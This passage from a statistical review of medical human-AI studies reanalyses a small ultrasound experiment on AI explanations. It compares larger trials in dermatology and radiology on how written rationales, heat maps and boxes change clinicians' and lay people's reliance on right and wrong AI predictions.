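| 6 | +0.4 | Not very useful; proof that the model is accurate would be enough |
| 7 | +1.2 | Made no clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | Caused a loss of interest in the model, so did not reveal its predictions |
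| 9 | +4.6 | Interesting to see how the AI reached its answer |

The mean change is −1.4 days and the standard deviation is 4.3 days. With ten clinicians, the standard error of the mean is 4.3 / √10, or about 1.4 days, and the 95% interval is:

−1.36 ± 2.26 × 1.37 = −4.5 to +1.7 days

So the data are compatible with anything from an average improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. An improvement of 4.5 days would be more than half as large as the effect of the predictions themselves. The non-significant result therefore does not show whether the explanations helped on average. If the true improvement were 1.4 days, a study of this size would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting it.

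Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages with independent t-tests, which are for comparing two separate groups of people. But the same ten people took part in both stages, and those with large errors in stage 2 tended to have large errors in stage 3 (the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.77). A paired analysis uses only each person's change between stages, which removes these stable differences in skill.

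| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 days | −6.6 to +3.8 days | 0.6 |
| Paired | 1.4 days | −4.5 to +1.7 days | 0.35 |

Neither result is significant, so the choice of test does not reverse the conclusion. But only the paired analysis makes an average harm of more than two days unlikely.

To show that explanations make no practical difference, a researcher would have to say in advance what change is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval around the estimated effect lies within that limit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* comes close to this. It reports that its design had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3.7 percentage points, and it treats smaller effects as bounds on the effect's size rather than evidence of no effect.

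### How many clinicians such a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of a given size at the usual 5% level, a paired study needs about this many clinicians:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the changes)² / (average change)²

For a change of 1.36 days, the required sample is 7.84 × 18.7 / 1.85, or about 80 clinicians. With two separate groups, each would need about 260. The 30 sonographers that Nicolson and colleagues had hoped to recruit would have given a 95% margin of about 1.6 days, still larger than the change they observed.

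The figure of 80 is rough because ten people are too few to estimate precisely how much changes vary. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 7.9 days, so a study might need between about 40 and 260 clinicians. It is also better to plan for the smallest change that would matter to patients than for the change a small study found. If the smallest change that mattered were three days, about 18 clinicians would be enough.

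If clinicians respond differently, adding images helps much less than adding clinicians. Suppose real differences between clinicians account for 15 of the 18.7 units of variance in the changes, and chance variation between images accounts for the rest. Doubling the number of images would then reduce the variance of the average by about 10%, while doubling the number of clinicians would halve it.

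### Clinicians who improved and clinicians who got worse

Six clinicians improved with the explanations and four got worse. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that explanations helped some clinicians and hindered others. This may be true, but the results would also be mixed if explanations had no effect, because every clinician's error would still change a little between sessions, and about half the changes would be improvements.

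Other fields have often made this mistake. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial to show how easily researchers see "responders" and "non-responders" when they look only at the treated patients and ignore the spread in the placebo group. According to *Expanding the investigation of meaningful effects in physiology research*, random variation within each person can sometimes account for all the apparent differences in response.

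The share of the spread in the ultrasound study that could be due to chance depends on how much a clinician's error on the same image varies between sessions. If the change in error on a single image has a standard deviation of 15 days, chance would give the clinicians' average changes over 65 images a standard deviation of 15 / √65, or 1.9 days. That would account for about 19% of the observed variance.

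In stage 1, errors on individual images had a standard deviation of 19.8 days. A less favourable assumption is that errors in stages 2 and 3 varied as much, and that a clinician's two errors on the same image were unrelated. The change on one image would then have a standard deviation of 28 days, and chance would account for about 64% of the variance. That estimate is probably too high, because an image that is hard on one day tends to be hard on the next, and the predictions made large errors less common. So variation between images probably doesn't explain all the differences.

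Chance can also affect a whole session, since a clinician may judge every scan a week too old on one day and not on another. Adding more images to the session will not average that out. Clinicians may also have learned at different speeds. Clinician 3 improved by 2.8 days but said that the explanations had no real influence, which suggests that some of the changes had other causes.

The errors of clinicians 4 and 6, who always agreed with the model, changed by only −1.1 and +0.4 days. Their estimates always fell within the model's range, which left almost no room for change. The large changes came from clinicians who sometimes disagreed with the model. Clinician 0 agreed with it on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Clinician 8's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. Because the model was much more accurate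 than the clinicians, anything that made them follow it more would usually reduce their error, whether or not they understood the explanations.

### Did the clinicians know whether explanations helped them?

Clinicians who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between this rating and the change in MAE was −0.74, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew when explanations helped or hindered them, unlike the intensive care doctors studied by Nagendran and colleagues, whose ratings were unrelated to their prescriptions.

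With ten people, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from −0.93 to −0.21, so it could be strong or weak. It was also the strongest among the 47 factors that Nicolson and colleagues tested against the change in MAE in their supplement, including age, experience and questionnaire answers. If none of these factors mattered, two or three would still be expected to have p-values below 0.05, and three did. The strictest correction for 47 tests would require a p-value below about 0.001.

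All three significant factors were opinions about the explanations, which makes chance a little less likely. But the three factors are closer to one result than to three, because someone who calls the explanations helpful is also likely to say they increased trust. Two of the three questions had identical correlations.

The clinicians also gave these opinions after finishing stage 3. Someone who had changed many estimates after seeing the explanations could reasonably conclude that the explanations had helped. Their rating would then reflect how much they had moved towards the model, not whether they could tell good explanations from bad. Nothing recorded before stage 3 predicted who would improve. A stronger test would be to have clinicians rate the explanations on practice cases, then check whether those ratings predict their results on new cases.

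There is another pattern when the clinicians are grouped by whether they found the explanations helpful. The table gives average ratings out of 5 after stages 2 and 3, using the supplement's timings.

| Statement | Not helpful (6 clinicians) | Helpful (4 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's estimates were accurate | 4.17, then 2.83 | 3.25, then 3.50 |
| I trust the algorithm | 3.50, then 2.83 | 3.00, then 3.25 |
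| I distrust the algorithm | 2.17, then 3.33 | 3.00, then 2.75 |
| I would be comfortable using machine learning for gestational age | 4.17, then 3.83 | 4.50, then 3.00 |

The six who disliked the explanations came to see the predictions as much less accurate, even though the predictions were the same in both stages. Unconvincing explanations may have led them to doubt predictions that had seemed fine before. But comfort with clinical use fell most among the four who had found the explanations helpful, which dislike of the explanations would not account for. With groups this small, one person's change of mind can produce either pattern.

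### The clinician who did not reveal the predictions

Clinician 8 wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and reported that they did not reveal the predictions in stage 3. The software apparently hid each prediction until the clinician chose to see it. Yet 69% of this clinician's estimates fell inside the model's range, compared with an average of 35% when clinicians had no access to the predictions. The clinician may have looked at some predictions, or worked them out from the ages of the training images in the explanations.

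This clinician gave up on the predictions because of the explanations, so the loss of accuracy may be an effect of the explanations. Excluding the clinician for not following the procedure would make the average change −2.0 days, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to +1.1, but it would be like leaving out patients who stopped taking a drug because of its side effects. A hospital that adds explanations to its software will also have some users who react this way.

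The main analysis should therefore include every clinician as assigned, and estimate the effect of offering explanations. Researchers can report the result without clinician 8 as a secondary analysis, to address the narrower question of what happens when clinicians look at everything. They should also be cautious about this clinician's WoA in stage 3, because it cannot measure the influence of predictions the clinician did not see. Recording when each prediction and explanation is opened would show researchers which ones each clinician viewed. If the finished product would show predictions automatically, the study software should do the same.

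### A mixed model for clinicians and cases

Paired tests on ten averages are simple and valid, but they discard information about individual images. Analysing all 1,950 estimates as if they were independent goes wrong in the other direction, as with the confidence ratings. A mixed model uses every estimate while allowing for the fact that some come from the same clinician or the same image. For a three-stage study, it can take this form:

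*y* = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ + *pᵢ*)*P* + (*b*₂ + *xᵢ*)*E* + *cᵢ* + *sⱼ* + *mᵢⱼ* + *r*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y* | The error of clinician *i* on image *j* in one stage |
| *P* and *E* | *P* is 1 when the prediction is available and *E* is 1 when the explanation is; otherwise they are 0 |
| *b*₀ | The average error without AI |
| *b*₁ and *b*₂ | The average effects of the prediction and of adding the explanation |
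| *cᵢ* | How far this clinician's unaided error is from the average |
| *pᵢ* and *xᵢ* | How far this clinician's responses to the prediction and the explanation are from the average |
| *sⱼ* | How much harder or easier this image is than the average |
| *mᵢⱼ* | How much harder or easier this image is for this clinician in particular |
| *r* | Everything else, including chance |

In the ultrasound study, *b*₀ would be about 23.5 days, *b*₁ about −7.8 and *b*₂ about −1.4. The terms with an *i* or *j* are random effects, which means the model treats clinicians and images as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each term varies. If the *xᵢ* have a standard deviation near zero, clinicians all respond to explanations in much the same way. If the standard deviation is three days and the average effect is −1.4, about a third of clinicians would do worse with explanations.

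The random effects for images matter because all ten clinicians saw the same 65 images. A few images with unusually good or bad explanations could shift everyone's results in the same direction, and a paired test on clinicians' averages would not account for this. With enough data, researchers can also let the effect of the explanation vary by image. They can add a term for whether the AI was closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided estimate, and use a logistic version of the model for yes-or-no answers.

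Studies differ in whether clinicians or cases vary more. In *Bridging the experience gap*, an experiment with anaesthetists, differences between participants accounted for 40% of the variance in accuracy and differences between scenarios for only 3%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found large differences between cases and almost none between participants. Researchers should therefore plan random effects for both participants and cases in advance and keep them even if one is close to zero, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did.

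An estimated variance of zero does not prove that there are no differences. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), an experiment on classifying news, estimated the variance between articles as exactly zero, but it had only about six decisions for each of its 60 articles, too few to detect modest differences.

### Testing whether responses really differ

Researchers usually check a random effect with a likelihood-ratio test, which fits the model with and without the term and measures how much more probable the data are with it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for clinical decisions, used such tests to justify random effects for images and participants, and found strong support for them (p < 0.0001).

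That result shows, as expected, that some participants and images had better outcomes than others. To find out whether clinicians differ in how they respond to explanations, researchers have to test *xᵢ*, not *cᵢ*. Because a standard deviation cannot be negative, the ordinary p-value for testing a single one is about twice as large as it should be. Researchers can halve it or use a simulation. With ten clinicians, the test will often miss real differences.

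Even a clear result would not settle the question in this study, because each clinician had only one session with explanations. *xᵢ* therefore combines the clinician's response to explanations with everything else that differed that day. Senn (2015), in *Mastering variation*, observes that writers in the medical literature often misunderstand how to separate such sources of variation.

The most direct solution is to repeat the comparison. *Response heterogeneity* explains that a trial can identify individual responses if each person receives both treatments more than once. Clinicians who benefit from explanations the first time should then also benefit the second time. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* used this design with 15 people and correlated their first and second responses. With so few people, the correlation had to be at least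 0.44 to be significant.

But repeating a treatment works only if its effect wears off, and *Response heterogeneity* casts doubt on this for psychological therapies. The effect of explanations may not wear off either, which would also be a problem in an ordinary crossover.

The control arm described earlier, in which clinicians see the predictions alone again, avoids this difficulty. Changes vary in the control arm because of chance and practice, and in the explanation arm because of those and any real differences in response. *How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?* recommends estimating the real differences from the extra variance:

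Real standard deviation = √(explanation arm's SD² − control arm's SD²)

If the changes had a standard deviation of 4.3 days with explanations and 3.0 days without, real differences in response would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 days. If the standard deviation were 4.3 days in both arms, there would be no evidence of real differences. This method measures how much clinicians differ but does not identify which of them benefit.

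### Radiologists' varied responses to predictions

The much larger chest X-ray study by Yu and colleagues, with 140 radiologists, suggests that real differences between clinicians are common, although its AI gave predictions without explanations. They measured benefit as how much the AI reduced a radiologist's average error on a 100-point scale.

Across all findings, the benefit ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points, with an average close to zero. It ranged from −8.9 to +5.6 points for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all. The radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, so the AI could noticeably change how a radiologist ranked among colleagues. But radiologists who were more accurate without AI tended to remain more accurate with it.

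These ranges already allow for chance. Yu and colleagues used a method called empirical Bayes, which moves each person's result towards the group average, and moves it further when the result is less certain:

Adjusted result = average + weight × (own result − average)

The weight is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences. Applying the method to the ultrasound study shows how much depends on the amount of chance variation.

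| Share of variance due to chance | Clinician 0 (observed −7.1) | Clinician 9 (observed +4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | −6.0 days | +3.5 days |
| 64% | −3.4 days | +0.8 days |

On the second assumption, only clinicians 8 and 9 would still appear to have been harmed by the explanations, and only slightly.

Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists into those with an above-average benefit and the rest, and found a highly significant difference in benefit between the two groups. This is weaker evidence of real differences than it seems, because groups divided by benefit will differ in benefit. The spread that remains after the adjustment is better evidence. The difference between the two groups is useful mainly as a benchmark for other groupings. It was 0.83 points, whereas groups formed from radiologists' experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI differed by only 0.02.

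The study also shows how easily chance can make unaided skill seem to predict benefit from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases next time, with or without help, so weak performers will seem to benefit most. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with roughly a third of a point more benefit (p < 0.001). When they used split sampling, measuring skill and benefit on separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant.

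The ultrasound results may contain the same illusion. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.8 between clinicians' errors in stage 2 and their changes in stage 3, so those who did worst with the predictions alone tended to improve most with explanations, though some of them may really have had more to gain. Researchers with the full data could check by measuring stage 2 errors on half the images and the changes on the other half, but this would not remove the effect of a clinician having a bad day.

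A clinician's response also depends on the cases. In the experiment that supplied Yu and colleagues' data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists but did not improve average performance. It improved performance when it was confident that a finding was absent and worsened it when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that a finding was absent. Two radiologists who use AI in the same way could therefore benefit differently just because one had more of the cases where it helps.

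The researchers draw different lessons from this variation. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist on representative cases before deciding whether to provide AI, which would take many cases. In the ultrasound study, 65 images would give each clinician's change a margin of error of 3.6 to 6.8 days on the assumptions above, and halving that margin would take four times as many images. Nicolson and colleagues would rather look for explanations that most clinicians respond to in the same way, for instance by linking them to diagnostic guidelines or training clinicians to use them.

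Agarwal and colleagues propose deciding how to use AI by case instead of by clinician. In their calculations, it was best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only a few to a radiologist using the AI. A hospital could sort cases this way using the AI's prediction for each one, whereas neither study found a characteristic that predicts which clinicians will benefit from AI.

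## What explanations add to predictions in larger experiments

The ultrasound study had only ten clinicians, too few to show whether explanations help on average. Larger experiments give more precise estimates, and several report separate results for right and wrong predictions. Their results differ on which explanations help, partly because they compared different things.

### Four kinds of assistance with skin disease

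In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance with primary care physicians, medical students and lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. The details here come from the 2025 preprint, whose headline figures match those Xu gives for the published version in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

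| | Lay people | Physicians and students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 physicians, 320 students |
| Task | Melanoma or harmless mole? | Name up to three possible skin diseases |
| Photographs per person | 12 | 12 |
| Correct AI predictions | 10 of 12 | About 9.5 of 12 |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% (physicians' first-listed diagnosis) |

Each participant received one kind of assistance, chosen at random. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, or a written rationale.

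A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons behind it. The rationales were therefore arguments for a fixed conclusion and could not show how the classifier had reached it. The instructions also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have made the rationales sound more confident.

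The experiments also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the human-first arms, participants answered alone, then saw the output and could revise their answer. In the AI-first arms, they saw the output together with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the output hidden.

### Why written rationales misled lay people

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, still below the 83.3% the AI scored alone. The table shows the change in accuracy with each kind of assistance, in percentage points.

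| Assistance | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives the added effect of the rationale, which was a gain of 4.8 points when the AI was right and a loss of 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but the rationale widened the gap between right and wrong predictions by 11.3 points, which is significant (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that rationales made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

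Following the AI more raises average accuracy if the AI is usually right. On these figures, adding a rationale would pay off as long as the AI erred in fewer than 42% of cases:

4.8 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.42

The written rationale ranked best of the four on average but did the most harm when the AI was wrong, and reporting only averages would have hidden this.

The average also combines an accuracy gain of 11.1 points on harmless moles with a gain of only 0.5 points on melanomas, which is no measurable change. The AI would have spared people some needless worry without helping them find more cancers.

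Xu and colleagues suggest that a written rationale persuades because it takes little effort to follow. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images, whereas a sentence connects a feature directly to a conclusion. After reading about an irregular border, they may see one in an ambiguous photograph. The rationales rarely invented features and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to judge. In one example, the classifier misclassified an atypical but harmless mole as melanoma, and the rationale cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves as evidence.

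The training may have strengthened this effect. Lay participants first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that starts with asymmetry and an irregular border. The researchers had prompted GPT-4V to follow the same rule, so even a wrong rationale used criteria that participants had just learned.

Lay people also had trouble judging how good a rationale was. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation poorly, lay people did about 11 points better with rationales than with heat maps, and about 9 points better than with similar images. They apparently accepted the right answer despite the poor reasons. When the AI was wrong but the dermatologists rated its explanation highly, lay people did 12 points worse with rationales than with heat maps (p = 0.033). These are a few of many comparisons,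 so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

### Whether physicians resisted the AI's errors

The AI raised the share of photographs for which physicians listed the right diagnosis first, from 11.5% to 33.0%. It also raised the share for which they included the right diagnosis among their three, from 16.1% to 59.6%. The table shows the gain from each kind of assistance, in percentage points.

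| Assistance | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction. This is true for the first-listed diagnosis, but they did best with heat maps when all three diagnoses counted. The differences are too uncertain to rank the four conditions. For the first-listed diagnosis, adding a rationale to the prediction could plausibly have had any effect from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

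The prediction itself had a large effect. The AI was right on about 80% of the photographs, and its predictions helped physicians close about a third of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's when only their first diagnosis was counted, and about two-thirds when all three were counted. Physicians often seem to have added the AI's diagnosis to their list without ranking it first.

When the AI was wrong, no kind of assistance changed physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Xu explains in Zewe's article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

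This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it because the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. If they would have been right on about 11.5% of these photographs without the AI, their accuracy could not have dropped by more than 11.5 points even if they had copied every error. Lay people were right far more often, so their accuracy could have dropped much further. The type of question also matters, because someone choosing between melanoma and a harmless mole always gives up a right answer when switching to a wrong prediction, while a physician naming a skin disease may replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

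The number of informative decisions was also small. Together, the 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions, and would have been right without the AI in about 44 of those cases. Only physicians in the human-first arms answered before seeing the AI's answer. If they made up half the physicians, about 22 decisions could show whether anyone abandoned a right answer, which is five or six for each kind of assistance.

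Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer because both did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005).

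These results fit the idea that expertise protects against deference, but some people who meet the definition of deferential may have ignored the AI. A physician with an 11.5% chance of getting a hard case right without advice would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time. If the AI was also wrong on both, that physician would be counted as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate without AI, because less accurate participants are more likely to meet the definition by chance.

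Written rationales may have helped physicians judge their own answers. Across physicians who saw rationales, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This suggests that more confident physicians were more accurate, but the group probably had only about 26 physicians, judging by the reported p-value. The correlation also does not show that any individual physician's confidence was calibrated.

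### What happened when the AI went first

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Human-first lay people scored 0.5 points higher than AI-first lay people (p = 0.65), and human-first physicians scored 2.0 points lower than AI-first physicians (p = 0.57). For physicians, the plausible range ran from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. AI-first participants gave their final answers with the AI's output hidden, which is not how most products work. But the conclusion is the same when comparing the answers each group gave with the output available, where the differences were less than 1 point.

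Even with equal average accuracy, participants who saw the AI's prediction first could have made more mistakes when it was wrong. The preprint's abstract states that this order led to worse outcomes in those cases for both lay people and physicians, but its text and tables do not compare the two orders' accuracy on wrong predictions. The preprint bases the claim on the share of deferential participants, who by definition missed every case that the AI got wrong.

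Among lay people, this share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant for any kind of assistance (p = 0.067 to 0.17). Among physicians, the share rose most with written rationales, by 19.0 points before adjustment and 12.1 points after (p = 0.15). With only a prediction, the order barely affected physicians' deference. An explanation shown before the physician has thought about the case may therefore be more persuasive than a bare prediction, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

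The public accounts differ in how firmly they state the result. Xu told Columbia DBMI that even physicians visibly deferred to the AI, particularly when rationales came first. The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the data better. The veterinary X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues remains better evidence that the order changes what people decide.

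### Boxes and typical images on chest X-rays

An earlier experiment, published in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians. The group consisted of 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of all participants were residents. They received simulated AI advice while diagnosing the eight chest X-rays from Gaube and colleagues' experiments. The advice was wrong in two cases, chosen at random for each physician.

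The design was split evenly between two kinds of explanation, and each physician saw only one. Local explanations were boxes around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Prototype explanations showed a typical X-ray of the diagnosis next to the patient's.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 points |
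| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |

The advantage of boxes when the advice was right is well supported (adjusted p < 0.001). It was largest for a rib fracture (64% with boxes against 46% without) and a hiatus hernia (97% against 80%), which physicians can easily overlook until someone points them out. For a collapsed right lung, physicians did equally well with and without boxes.

The result for wrong advice is much less certain. Physicians saw wrong advice only 429 times. Even if those decisions were independent, boxes could have had any effect from lowering accuracy by 11 points to raising it by 6.

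Every prediction came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what either kind of explanation added. Boxes might have helped, or typical images might have hindered. Radiologists also made both kinds of explanation by hand, like the arrows in Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. It was higher with boxes, including when the advice was wrong. The researchers suggest that boxes encourage people to rely on advice without checking it. But physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 on advice with typical images, so quicker agreement may only mean that a box takes less time to inspect than a second X-ray. Physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with one explanation than with the other.

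When the AI's advice was right, boxes had a clear advantage among non-radiologists only if the AI displayed high confidence, and among radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. The confidence figure may not be the only cause, because the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose clearer typical images when the displayed confidence was high.

### When good explanations support wrong predictions

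*Fool Me Once?*, also from 2024, compared heat maps with written explanations. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of assistance: a prediction alone, or a prediction with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The order of the four was random. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants decided whether it was present. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases.

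Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but one classifier made all the predictions. The rationales came from a model trained on real radiology reports.

Accuracy over all the cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both (p < 0.05 for each). Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions.

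The experiment also tested what happens when an explanation's quality does not match the prediction's. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a cloudy area in the lung but names the wrong cause.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
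|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

When the AI's diagnosis is wrong, a revealing explanation gives poor reasons, so the reader can notice the error, while a misleading one gives good observations that make the diagnosis look sound. Participants who saw a misleading rationale agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than those who saw no explanation (p < 0.05). When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text did better than heat maps by 6.6 points, because people accepted the AI's answer anyway. Xu and colleagues found much the same among lay people.

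The effect of heat maps depended more on whether the explanation matched the prediction. When it did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. When it did, accuracy was highest with heat maps and text together, 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Seeing both may let people check whether the text describes what the heat map highlights.

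The radiologists rated the explanations that the model happened to produce, so the researchers did not control which X-rays had good ones. X-rays with clear signs may be easier both to explain and to judge. Many of the p-values are also just below 0.05. Still, each participant saw 24 wrong predictions, which makes this experiment more informative about over-reliance than experiments in which each participant saw two or three.

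The participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. Almost four in five ranked text first or second of the four options, and heat maps came last on average. Participants also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both had the same error rate. X-rays took longer to read with explanations, at 39.6 seconds each with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, compared with 36.0 without any.

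### Formats of language-model explanation for radiologists

Text explanations did better in an experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each (2,020 assessments). The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis.

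One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- **Diagnosis only:** the most likely diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each.
- **Step by step:** one diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | 95% interval |
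|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | +5.3 to +19.2 |

Only the step-by-step format clearly improved on working without AI. It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors.

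But the formats changed the predictions as well as the explanations. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Each case counts for 5 points, so the extra right answer could account for much of the 7.2-point difference if it helped most radiologists on that case. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics also made the advantage over the diagnosis alone less certain (7.0 points, p = 0.081).

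The differential diagnosis list included the right answer in 80% of cases, as often as the step-by-step format did, but put it first in only 65%. Radiologists still did worse with the list than with the step-by-step format. They may have found it hard to choose from five options, or may simply have followed the AI's first choice.

To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would need to generate the step-by-step answers first, then show half of the radiologists the whole answers and the other half only the diagnoses from those answers. Both groups would see the same predictions.

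A much smaller experiment found no effect of format on accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format affected the time they took, their mental effort and their trust, which was highest for highlighted text. But their accuracy averaged 97.5% with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so a better format had almost no room to improve it.

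### Comparing the experiments

The table shows the effect of the prediction alone, then the difference between two explanations or between an explanation and none. All effects are in percentage points of accuracy, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Experiment | AI error rate | Prediction alone, against no AI | Explanations compared | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
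|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 17% | +4.8* | Written rationale, against prediction only | +2.9 | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 21% | +25.8* | Written rationale, against prediction only | −8.1 | −10.0 | +2.8 |
| Chest X-rays, 220 physicians | 25% | – | Boxes, against typical images | +5.1 | +7.5* | −2.5 |
| *Fool Me Once?* | 30% | – | Text, against heat maps | Not significant | – | −6.2* |
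| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 25% | +5.0 | Step-by-step reasoning, against diagnosis only | +7.2* | – | – |

Expertise could explain why text misled some groups and helped others. The text made lay people and non-specialist doctors more likely to follow wrong predictions, whereas experienced radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning. But no experiment showed the same text and cases to both specialists and lay people, and Xu and colleagues say that their experiments with lay people and physicians are not directly comparable. Expertise is also unlikely to protect people completely from being misled, since physicians working in dermatology in the experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues often gave up right answers when the AI's citations seemed to support a wrong one.

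Even explanations with the same name differed. GPT-4V wrote short bullet points defending another model's diagnosis, while GPT-4 wrote almost 190 words on average about its own. The radiologists could also check GPT-4's reasoning against a description of the patient, whereas the primary care physicians had only a photograph. Visual explanations also varied. The boxes and arrows that helped physicians in the simulated experiments came from radiologists, while the heat maps in *Fool Me Once?* came from a model that often highlighted the wrong things. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations designed to resemble dermatologists' reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points over predictions alone.

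Differences in the AI's error rate can make the same effect look like a benefit in one experiment and like nothing in another. If lay people had responded to rationales in the same way but the AI had been wrong in 30% of cases, as in *Fool Me Once?*, the average gain would have halved:

0.70 × 4.8 − 0.30 × 6.5 = 1.4 points

The null result for all cases in *Fool Me Once?* and the small gain among lay people could therefore reflect similar behaviour.

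The outcome matters as well, since yes-or-no questions expose over-reliance more readily than open ones, and trust can rise without any effect on accuracy.

Some comparisons are impossible whatever the sample size. Neither chest X-ray experiment tested clinicians without AI, so neither can show whether the predictions helped. We also can't rank the typical X-rays in one of them against the similar images that Xu and colleagues used, because the tasks and participants were different.

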